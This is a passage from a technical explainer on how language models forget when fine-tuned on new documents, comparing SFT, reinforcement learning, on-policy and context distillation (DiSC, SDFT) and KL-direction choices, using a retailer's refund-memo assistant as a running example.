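The teacher had never trained on the documents, yet distilling from it didn't erase the new knowledge, probably because Tulu 3 prompts don't ask about the company. The retailer's original assistant gives "store" a probability of 0.70, so distilling from it on refund questions would train the wrong answer back in. The retailer should leave those questions out of this phase or put the memo in the teacher's prompt.

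### Why a model's own text can harm it

Even training entirely on chat lowered the instruction-following score. To investigate this, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers to Tulu 3 prompts. The model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update), even though this training should on average teach it nothing, because its probabilities already match the text.

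They propose that this happens because training uses small batches, which never match the model's probabilities exactly. The refund assistant, for example, gives "regional" a probability of 0.05. A batch of 20 sampled answers should contain the word once on average, but about 36% of such batches won't contain it at all, and training on one of those makes the word less likely. The model then differs from the one that wrote the data, so the rest of the data is off-policy and errors can build up over long answers.

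This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The data still pull the model toward its original state on average, so the score should settle at a somewhat lower level rather than fall without limit. When the learning rate shrank during the run, the decline stopped but the score didn't recover, which roughly fits this prediction.

On-policy distillation is less affected by unlucky batches than SFT. When student and teacher agree, the score log q − log p is zero for whichever token the student samples, so there is no update. With SFT, if "regional" appears in the data, the loss pushes its logit up by 0.95 even when the model's probability of 0.05 was already correct.

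### Staying close to the starting policy

A broader theory is that on-policy training forgets less because it keeps the model close to where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 or 0, with no penalty for drift. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, because a single pair of runs might differ only because one used gentler settings. RL-trained models learned the new tasks with almost no loss on older tests. SFT-trained models reached similar scores only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

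They found that one quantity predicted forgetting well across both methods. It is the forward KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on prompts from the new task:

drift = average over new-task prompts x of KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem. Researchers trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, drift explained 71%.

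RL tends to stay close to the starting policy. Suppose 8% of the assistant's answers say "the regional manager", 2% say "our regional manager", and the rest are wrong. RL rewards both correct wordings and raises their probabilities in proportion, toward 80% and 20%. Of all the policies that are always right, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy: −ln 0.10, or 2.30 nats. If a human writer prefers "our" and uses it in every SFT example, the model ends up 3.91 nats away, although it is no more correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always earns the reward. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a related result for a simple classifier: fitting the style of the examples can disrupt earlier predictions even when every example is correct.

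If this is right, SFT causes forgetting because of the answers it trains the model to imitate, and choosing better answers should reduce it. In the toy problem, SFT on the correct labels closest to the original model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than RL.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. For SFT they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall in score on tasks the model was not trained on, so a negative number is an improvement.

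| Training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

In one extreme case, SFT on the arithmetic puzzles cut the model's win rate from 41.6% to zero on a chat test that compares its answers with GPT-4's. When the model was trained with RL instead of SFT, its win rate was 42.0%.

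Chen and colleagues then looked for the part of RL that protects the model from forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's group comparison learned less but forgot about as little. The protection seems to come from training on text the model has generated recently. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused heavy forgetting, in line with the Qwen3-32B result. When the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass, SFT caused little or no forgetting. This is a useful compromise because generating text once per pass takes less compute than generating it at every step.

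### Where the theory falls short

The theory is weakest for documents. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured drift on their training documents and compared it with losses in instruction following and mathematics. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54 across two models and two document collections. Chen and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.52 in their experiments. RL also can't simply replace other ways of teaching documents, because a model almost never produces a fact it hasn't learned.

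Drift on the new task may be a proxy for drift on other tasks, which is harder to measure. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five Qwen models on mathematics and measured how far their predictions drifted on mathematics and on seven unrelated tests. Drift on the unrelated tests matched forgetting more consistently than drift on mathematics did. This is unsurprising, since a model's score on a test can't fall unless its answers change, but it means that a developer can't judge forgetting from the new task alone.

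Models trained with RL also forget when they learn tasks one after another. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions and navigation. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured on each task right after training on it, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. RL still lost less than SFT, but its 11-point loss is much larger than the near-zero figures in the table above. Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used older datasets, which the models may have seen in pretraining and could therefore retain more easily.

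On-policy distillation has a similar problem. Shenfeld and colleagues' 2026 paper on self-distillation reported learning new tasks without losing old abilities. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), whose method puts feedback in the teacher's prompt, reported a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO after training on one programming task. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the second method to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Its mathematics score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but was back down to 34.4% after the fourth. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, far below the 48.9% it had before the first stage. GRPO learned less in the first two stages but finished above the starting model in every category. These findings are compatible, since retaining abilities through one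 task is much easier than through four.

The choice of teacher also strongly affects how much a student learns and forgets. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, when the teacher was a copy of the student trained with RL, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.2 points in mathematics and lost only 0.2 elsewhere. When the teacher was a copy trained by SFT, it gained 2.2 and lost 2.7. With the larger Qwen3-8B base model, it got worse at both. A student can therefore pick up its teacher's forgetting even when it trains only on text it wrote itself.

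Forgetting depends on the training method as well as the source of the text. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model trained with SFT loses earlier knowledge, while one trained on the same data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, retains it.

### Cheaper remedies

Distillation adds a second training phase and requires running a teacher model, so developers usually try simpler remedies first. The table shows how several of these remedies performed when Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news passages.

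| Training | News questions | Instruction following | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Plain next-token | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
| Adding the model's own rephrasings | 42.9% | 63.9% | 28.3% | 71.3% |
| KL penalty | 40.1% | 69.8% | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 75.9% | 43.5% | 78.7% |
| Plain, lower learning rate | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |

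LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them, which limits how the model can change. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on programming instructions. LoRA also forgets less in the table, but it learns less. In the last row, a lower learning rate gives about the same result, so lowering the rate is worth trying before more elaborate methods.

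The evidence on LoRA conflicts even for the same model. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA, it lost no ability in instruction following, mathematics or programming. In the company-assistant experiment, Qwen3-8B with LoRA learned less about the documents and still lost instruction-following ability. The two experiments used different documents and training settings, and either difference could explain the conflict.

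The KL penalty helped only a little on the news passages, although a similar one nearly eliminated the loss of old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. There, the training and test questions had the same short format. In the news experiment, a penalty calculated on news passages had to protect mathematics. Luo and colleagues give a reason to expect this difference. They prove a limit on how much average reward a model can lose on an old task:

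loss on the old task ≤ B × √(H/2 × KL on the old task)

B is the largest possible difference in reward and H is the maximum response length. The KL must be measured on the old task's prompts and on text from the old model, but GRPO's usual KL penalty uses prompts from the new task. Adding that penalty raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%. But across three model sizes, it consistently reduced learning without consistently improving the final result.

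Replay trains on old material along with the new, so the loss includes the old behaviour. The 30% chat in the company-assistant experiment is an example. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new. SFT on new examples alone eventually reduces the old behaviour's probability to zero, but if a fraction λ of the examples are old, the old behaviour keeps a probability of λ. Real models can do much better, because the prompt usually indicates which behaviour is needed. The main difficulty is getting the old data, since a company that downloads a model rarely receives its training set. Sampling answers from the model is a reasonable substitute.

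Sparse updates change only a few weights. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) describes a version for models with a large bank of memory slots. Training updates only the slots that respond much more to the new text than to ordinary text. O'Neill and Partridge doubt that this can work for general models, because a neural network uses the same internal features for many purposes.

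After each task, Luo and colleagues' own method marks the weights that changed most and penalizes further changes to them. It reached a final accuracy of 67.3% on the five tasks, compared with 55.9% for the best RL method without this protection. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. The method has not yet been shown to work for document training.

Some RL updates look sparse only because of rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates they examined to a 16-bit number format that rounds small changes away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same and the updates were no longer sparse. This casts some doubt on Thinking Machines' suggestion that behaviour learned through RL is fragile because RL changes a small part of the network.

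### How complete is the restoration?

The company-assistant experiment brought the instruction-following score back to 83%, close to the original 85%, but the conditions were favourable. The teacher was an earlier version of the student, and the prompts came from a dataset for instruction following, the same skill the test measured. Thinking Machines reported no scores for mathematics or programming. The news experiment shows that these skills can also decline, and chat prompts might not restore them.

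*Agentic-OPD* (2026) reports less favourable results for models that carry out multi-step tasks. It finds that the best version from an RL run fails many tasks that earlier versions could solve. The method uses those earlier versions as teachers, but only on problems where the teacher does better and only on the student's failed attempts. Total scores improved in all five areas tested, but recovery was incomplete and some tasks got worse. An average close to the old level can hide such losses, so a developer should also compare results task by task.

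Developers can also plan for forgetting. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes a training sequence that puts RL for instruction following first, because this stage can make answers less appealing to people. Later stages repair that, and the early instruction-following model can then serve as a teacher.

Thinking Machines propose alternating between learning new documents and restoring old behaviour, but their experiment covered only one round. Choosing a teacher becomes difficult over many rounds. When Wang and colleagues let the teacher's weights follow the student's quickly, training collapsed after the third task. A frozen teacher prevented the collapse but not the forgetting. For a company that updates its model every month, another drawback is that the original model wasn't trained on any of the documents from earlier rounds. The retailer could use the original as the teacher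 for general chat and a more recent version for company questions, though it would have to check that the recent version hadn't already lost something.

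## Teaching a model to answer as if it had the document in front of it

The refund assistant answers correctly when the memo is in its prompt. Context distillation trains a model to give the same probabilities without a text as it gives with it. The teacher (with the memo) and the student (without it) start out as the same model, so the retailer doesn't need a stronger one. Their probabilities differ mainly where the memo matters. In "That needs approval from the regional manager", for example, they roughly agree on every word except "regional". This is a reason to expect less forgetting than from next-token training, which pushes the model toward the memo's phrasing and tone as well as its facts.

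In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation, which trains a model to respond as if it had a long, fixed prompt even when the prompt is absent. Their prompt showed how a helpful assistant behaves. In 2022, Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the idea to instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that neither project tried to teach the model what its training documents contain. Two methods from 2026, DiSC and SDFT, try to do this.

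### DiSC: predicting a sentence without the text before it

DiSC, short for distillation via split contexts, is Padmanabhan and colleagues' own method. It needs no questions and generates no text. Suppose the memo has a second sentence: "The regional manager replies within two working days." A model that has read the first sentence will expect "regional" after "The", and a model that starts at the second sentence won't. DiSC trains the model to predict the second sentence as if it had read the first:

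1. Make a frozen copy of the model to act as the teacher.
2. Choose five sentences from the document: the last one, and four picked at random from the others, leaving out the first.
3. Run the teacher over the whole document and keep its next-token probabilities for the chosen sentences.
4. Run the student over the chosen sentences, blocking its view of everything outside the sentence it is reading.
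5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is a forward KL divergence, averaged over the chosen sentences:

loss = average over i of KL(teacher(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) ‖ student(sᵢ))

DiSC takes little compute because each document needs one pass through the teacher and one through the student. But it teaches only what the earlier text helps to predict about the later text. When the teacher predicts "regional" in the first sentence of the memo, the word isn't in its context yet either. A fact that appears once and affects nothing afterwards gets little training, and a one-sentence memo gets none. News articles suit DiSC better because they tend to repeat their main point. A retailer could perhaps join several rewordings of a memo into one longer text, but Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test this.

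The researchers compared DiSC with plain next-token training on the 5,000 invented news passages from the forgetting experiments. For each method, they chose the learning rate that taught the most news while lowering scores in instruction following, mathematics or programming by no more than about five points. The last two columns give the average change across those three skills, in points.

| Model | News score before | After plain training | After DiSC | Skills, plain | Skills, DiSC |
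|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5% | 36.3% | 44.2% | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 33.9% | 44.9% | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 32.6% | 37.4% | −1.1 | −2.0 |

DiSC learned 4 to 11 points more than gentle fine-tuning in all four models. It also forgot slightly more in three of them, and a few losses exceeded the five-point limit, such as 5.5 points in mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B. Its advantage, more learning for a given amount of forgetting, is clearer when both methods train as hard as they usefully can. With DiSC, Llama reached 49.5% on the news and lost 10 points in instruction following, while with plain training it reached 35.1% and lost 17.

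### SDFT: scoring the student's own answers

DiSC trains on the document's words. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld and colleagues, the student trains on its own answers. For the refund question, one step goes like this:

1. Give the student only the question, and let it write an answer.
2. Give the teacher the question together with the memo, a worked answer or both. The prompt asks for a fresh response, so that the teacher doesn't simply copy.
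3. Run the teacher over the student's answer and record the probability it gives every possible token at every position.
4. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. Move the teacher's weights 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's.

The last step makes the teacher a moving average of recent versions of the student. Training with a frozen teacher was also stable but gave worse results, because the teacher didn't benefit from anything the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, since small random changes in one fed back into the other.

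Shenfeld and colleagues show that SDFT is also a kind of reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody has to write. They start from RL with a penalty for drifting from the current model πₖ, which looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ πₖ)

The best policy, π*, is known to have the form

π*(y | x) ∝ πₖ(y | x) × exp(r(y, x) / β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

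r(y, x) = β × [log π*(y | x) − log πₖ(y | x)] + constant

Normally a trainer knows the reward and has to search for π*. Shenfeld and colleagues turn this around by assuming that the model with the demonstration c in its prompt already behaves like π*. Putting that model into the formula, and dropping β and the constant, leaves the log-ratio of the informed model to the uninformed one:

r(y, x, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log πₖ(y | x)

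The ratio splits into one score per token, the same log q − log p as in the first section. This score therefore rewards "regional" and penalises "store". Maximising this reward is equivalent, on average, to reducing the reverse KL divergence from the teacher.

The method depends on the assumption that the informed model is about as good as the best policy and has moved no further from the current model than it needed to. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both parts on a task where the model must make the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems on its own and 100% with a demonstration. That improvement is weak evidence by itself because each demonstration contained the answer, but they also read 50 of the informed model's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The informed model was 0.68 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.26 for a model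 trained by SFT. For the memo, the first part of the assumption depends on whether the memo is correct and the model reads it properly.

### What SDFT learned

The disaster experiment from the first section used Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens. The test included both direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. Before training, the model scored zero on both kinds.

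| Method | All details correct | Some correct, nothing wrong | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| SFT on question-answer pairs | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Perfect retrieval | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The result on indirect questions suggests that the model can use the facts, not just repeat them. But the teacher had both the article and a worked answer in its prompt. With the article alone, SDFT scored 75% on the strict measure, lower than SFT. So a person or another model still has to write good answers, as GPT-5 did in this experiment.

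SDFT also worked well for teaching skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, tool use and medical questions, first separately and then in sequence. In the separate runs, SDFT beat SFT by 4 to 7 points on the new task, and its average on six older tests fell by at most a point, compared with 5 to 12 points for SFT. Following SFT with a phase of distillation from the original model recovered some of this loss, but the results were still worse than SDFT's. In the sequential run, the SDFT model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas the SFT model began losing each skill as soon as training moved on. Three skills are a short sequence, though, and a related method lost much more in the four-stage experiment described in the previous section.

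Another test used Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering. The medical training data contained only answers. SFT taught the model to imitate these short answers, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 while its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, accuracy rose to 43.7% and responses averaged 4,180 tokens. The teacher reasons in its usual way even when the demonstration contains no reasoning, so the student never has a short answer to copy. This is useful to companies, whose records often contain decisions without the reasons for them.

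SDFT took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long, because the student has to generate an answer at every step. It needs only one answer per question, whereas GRPO needs a group of them.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had much less success with SDFT. Across four models and four tasks, it scored below SFT in 14 of the 16 combinations. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.4% after SDFT, compared with 48.0% before any training and 70.5% after SFT. The models usually forgot less after SDFT than after SFT, but that is to be expected if they learned little. Zhu and colleagues used SDFT as a baseline for their own method, so perhaps they tuned it less carefully than its inventors did. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that SDFT is harder to get working than Shenfeld and colleagues' results imply.

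Their alternative drops the student's answer and has both copies predict the tokens of the reference answer, which only the teacher has in its prompt, so no generation is needed. The gain over SFT was small, at 0.6 to 1.8 points on average, but it appeared in all four models.

### Can a student learn a fact it never writes?

SDFT trains on what the student writes, and a student that doesn't know a fact will hardly ever write it. The student can still learn the fact, because comparing the full distributions covers every possible next token. In almost every answer about refunds, the student writes "approval from the", and the comparison at that point includes "regional" even if the student writes "store" next.

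How quickly it learns depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Write p for the student's probability of a token and q for the teacher's. A small training step pushes the token's logit by an amount proportional to

reverse KL: p × [log(q / p) + KL(student ‖ teacher)]

forward KL: q − p

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, derive the reverse-KL formula. The factor p in front is the problem. For "regional", with p = 0.05 and q = 0.90, the two pushes are

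reverse: 0.05 × (2.89 + 2.11) = 0.25

forward: 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

An assistant that gives "regional" a probability of 0.05 has half an idea already. An unfamiliar surname or product code might start at 0.0001. Dividing the rest of the probability between the other words in the same proportions as before gives

reverse: 0.0001 × (9.10 + 2.42) = 0.001

forward: 0.90 − 0.0001 = 0.90

The lower the probability the student gives the word, the weaker the reverse-KL push becomes, while the forward-KL push gets slightly stronger. If every step moved the logits by these amounts, the word's probability would rise from 0.0001 to 0.5 in about 7 steps with forward KL and about 600 with reverse KL. Training won't follow these figures closely, because tokens share weights and optimisers rescale updates. Both losses are minimised when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they differ in how long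 the student takes to get there, and most training budgets are closer to 7 steps than to 600.

Scoring only the sampled token, as the simplest form of on-policy distillation does, is even worse. The average gradient is the same as with full reverse KL, but about four-fifths of it comes from the one answer in 10,000 that contains the word.

The weak push from reverse KL may explain why SDFT worked better with forward KL, and later experiments support this explanation. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) taught models random tables of digits, which cannot be worked out by reasoning. The student trained on its own text, with a teacher that had learned extra tables. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised recall of those tables from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B. Training on the teacher's text instead of the student's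 made almost no difference.

They also tried 809 questions about events of 2026. The teacher answered 85% correctly, but after reverse-KL distillation the student scored 10%, slightly less than before. Tang and Yang's teachers had learned the facts through fine-tuning rather than from a document in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues put the answer in the teacher's prompt, but their method was also less accurate with reverse KL than with forward KL, on both recent news and tool use. The title of Tang and Yang's paper is therefore true of on-policy distillation as most people run it, but too broad for the method as a whole.

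### Facts that take many tokens

The refund fact is an unusually simple case because it depends on a single word. Cho and colleagues give the example of a student that has to learn the code ABCD. If the student starts by writing X, every later comparison is about how to continue from X, so it learns nothing about what follows A. It has to learn A first, then B after A, and so on. A document that supplies the text avoids this delay because the student practises all four letters in the same update.

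Cho and colleagues tested this by putting 64 random codes in a document and varying the codes' length and the number of possible characters. With forward KL, students training on their own text learned short codes well. Their recall collapsed when the codes grew from 23 tokens to 64, even though the overall difficulty was about the same, while students training on the teacher's text still did well. With reverse KL, students had not fully learned even the easiest codes after 400 steps, whereas with forward KL they had learned them within 100.

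The teacher also becomes less useful once an answer has gone wrong. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an arithmetic test in which the share of correct tokens that the teacher predicted fell from 80.4% to 3.8% as researchers corrupted more of the text it had to continue. In the refund example, once the student has written "store", the teacher will not penalize "manager".

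Real documents gave a similar result. Cho and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 biomedical papers, one at a time, and asked for up to five ranked answers to each question. The model scores 1 on a question if its first answer is right, 1/2 if its second is, and so on. The untrained model averaged 0.151 without the paper and 0.748 with it.

| Who writes the training answers | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
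|---|---|---|
| The student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| The teacher, with new answers each time | 0.310 | 0.464 |

Changing the loss affected the score far more than changing whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. Ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers scored 0.446, well above the standard on-policy method, which trains on student text with reverse KL. None of these methods came near the score with the paper in the prompt, so they still fall far short of retrieval for long technical documents.

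Cho and colleagues' own method decides at each token how much help the student needs. It measures the forward KL divergence κ at that position and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

g = 1 − exp(−κ / τ)

The next token then comes from a blend of the two models, with weight g on the teacher, and the loss shifts from reverse KL toward forward KL by the same amount. In the refund example, κ is 2.39. With τ set to 3, g is 0.55, which raises the chance of "regional" appearing in the training answer from 5% to 52%. For most other words, g stays near zero, so the tokens come almost entirely from the student.

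This method scored 0.486 on the biomedical papers. With τ at 3 it scored 0.469, although g exceeded one half at fewer than 4% of tokens. Most of the missing knowledge is apparently in a small number of tokens. The method takes about as much computation as on-policy distillation, but the teacher has to stay in memory while the student generates text.

Student-written text is more useful for teaching skills. On Shenfeld and colleagues' tool task, training on a fixed set of answers from the informed teacher worked better than SFT but not as well as SDFT. When Tang and Yang's student models already knew the facts and had to learn to combine them in a new order, on-policy distillation brought them to 79% on arrangements not seen in training. A retailer that wants its assistant to know its refund limits should probably use forward KL on text written by the teacher, or on a mix that includes some.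 The student's own text is better suited to teaching the assistant how to handle a complaint over several turns.

### Small models and borrowed phrases

A teacher that makes poor use of its prompt gives a poor training signal. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Zhu and colleagues' worst result came from an 8-billion-parameter model. A retailer can easily test its model before training by asking it some refund questions with the memo in the prompt. If the model gets them wrong, it won't be a useful teacher.

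DiSC seems less sensitive to model size, since it worked with a 3-billion-parameter model. Predicting the next sentence of an article is easier than understanding what a demonstration shows and applying it to someone else's answer.

A student can also learn to refer to a text it doesn't have. A teacher that has the text tends to begin answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", and Shenfeld and colleagues' students sometimes did the same with no text in the prompt. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly stopped this without lowering accuracy. But such references can also occur later in an answer. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), the teacher's prompt contained an outline of the reasoning that the student couldn't see, and when the teacher continued from the middle of a student's solution, it sometimes mentioned the outline by name. The retailer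 should search a sample of answers for these phrases, because a customer who reads "according to the memo" may reasonably ask to see it.

### When the document comes back

Few companies would switch off their search system after training, so the assistant will often have the memo in its prompt as well as in its weights. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that putting the original text back in the prompt made the trained model less accurate in 8 of the 14 combinations of model and task they tested.

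After training to answer without its instructions, Llama 3.2 3B answered 74.8% of a set of medical questions correctly without them and 65.3% with them. Of the questions it answered correctly without the instructions, it got 15.7% wrong when they were restored. For another model, in a simple navigation game, that figure was 41.2%. The usual loss trains the student model only without the text in its prompt, so it doesn't constrain how the same weights behave when the text is present.

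Wang and colleagues' remedy adds a second term that keeps the model's answers the same in both situations:

loss = distillation loss + β × KL(student without the text ‖ student with the text)

The extra term uses the student without the text as a fixed reference, so no gradients flow through it. The term requires one more pass per step. With it, restoring the text spoiled correct answers less often in 12 of the 14 cases, and the rate fell by 7.2 points on average across all 14. The term can also make the model ignore text that would have helped. In one game, a student that still benefited from the hints won 86.5% of the time with them, but only 70.1% after training with the extra term.

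The texts in these experiments were instructions and hints rather than documents full of facts, and each combination was trained only once. Some evidence suggests that the results are better with documents, since Yang's EntiGraph model did slightly better with search than with training alone. The remedy still calls for caution in a company whose rules change, because a model trained to answer the same way with or without the refund memo may also make less use of next year's memo. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to change the limit in the prompt and ask again.

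### Losses in long reasoning

The most serious objection to self-distillation is that it can worsen the performance of models that reason at length. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models on mathematics with a teacher that had the full solution in its prompt. All five got worse on competition problems when they could write up to 38,912 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, and Qwen3-8B fell from 63.5% to 57.8%, while OLMo-7B-Think's score barely changed. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, so a test using only those limits would have missed the decline.

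The solution in the teacher's prompt appears to be responsible for the lower scores. A larger teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's score to 39.2% when its prompt didn't include the solution, and lowered it to 35.0% when it did. With the answer already in its prompt, the teacher has little reason to express doubt, and it often gives a low probability to the student's "wait" or "maybe", even in solutions that end correctly. After training with the larger informed teacher, the student used "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens instead of 3.9. Kaur and colleagues don't claim that losing these words causes the lower scores, but the words mark places where a model reconsiders, so using fewer of them probably means it checks its work less.

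*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) supports this interpretation. After a student's mistake, the teacher shifted probability toward words of self-correction when its prompt contained a critique of that particular attempt, but not when it contained the correct solution.

These findings seem to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' success on a reasoning model. One difference is that their demonstrations contained only answers, and Kaur and colleagues also found much less damage when the teacher had only the final answer. Response length also differed, with the medical responses averaging about 4,000 tokens. Turning off the reasoning mode during training also protected Qwen3-4B, which scored 59.1% before training and 59.0% after. This last option is attractive for a company assistant, because looking up who approves a refund requires little reasoning. Kaur and colleagues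 tested only mathematics, so it is still unclear whether learning facts this way harms long reasoning.

### Faults the teacher passes on

The teacher's predictions follow the memo even when the memo is wrong. If someone typed "regional" where the company meant "district", the teacher gives "regional" a probability of 0.90, the implicit reward is highest for that wrong answer, and the student learns it.

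A model's existing knowledge can provide some protection against errors in the training material. *UniSD* (2026) tested this kind of error by putting wrong answers into 5% to 20% of the demonstrations for science questions. The two best versions of self-distillation stayed within 0.8 points of their accuracy with clean data, while SFT, which used the wrong answers as targets, lost 5.2 points. Those two versions gave less weight to the teacher's guidance when it depended heavily on which demonstration the teacher had. The teacher also knew some science, which could partly offset a wrong answer. A teacher would have no independent knowledge of the retailer's refund policy, so training would probably pass on the errors in a wrong memo almost unchanged.

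The length of an error also affects whether the student learns it exactly. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes a teacher that researchers had fine-tuned to replace a real product code with an invented one in some of its answers. With forward KL, the student learned to depart from the real code but did not learn the invented one. This fits the ABCD example, because the student could practise the later characters of the invented code only after writing the earlier ones. The student can therefore learn a wrong word in a memo exactly, but it may turn a wrong account number into a third number that is harder to trace because it appears in none of the company's files.

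Gaps in the document do less harm here than in the rewriting methods, where a generator that has to produce a question and answer about every topic is more likely to invent something. If the memo doesn't mention exchanges, having it in the prompt barely changes what the teacher predicts about them, so the student has little to learn. However, the teacher may respond that the memo doesn't cover exchanges, and the student could learn to repeat that even when nothing in its prompt identifies the memo.

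Contradictory documents cause a different problem. Suppose half the training steps use the old memo, which sets a limit of 300 euros, and half use the new one, which sets it at 500. For a refund of 400 euros, the teacher gives "regional" a probability of 0.90 and "store" 0.05 with the old memo, and the reverse with the new one. The student's prompt doesn't show which memo is in use, so the forward-KL loss is lowest when the student matches the average, 0.475 for each. It would then give customers one answer or the other roughly at random. Putting both memos in the teacher's prompt, with their dates, should work better because the teacher can then apply the newer one, but the retailer still has to notice that both memos set the same limit.

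## Turning documents into questions for reinforcement learning

A person can write a scoring rule for the refund memo in a minute, but doing that for ten thousand documents would be tedious, so researchers have automated the scoring in two ways. One method hides part of a document and rewards the model for predicting it. The other has a language model write questions about the document, each with an answer key.

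### Rewarding a correct prediction

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task. The model reads the start of a document, reasons in writing, then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the document's next token (or next few tokens) and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO compares them. Many tokens are easy to guess without reasoning, so a small model first estimates how uncertain each one is, and training skips the easy ones.

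They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Accuracy on the hardest tokens in held-out solutions rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8%, and the model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On a separate test of 200 mathematics questions, RL raised the score from 51.2% to 56.3%, while ordinary next-token training on the same text cut it to 10.7%. The gain is only about ten questions, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Ordinary training may have taught the model to copy the terse style of the written solutions and stop reasoning at length.

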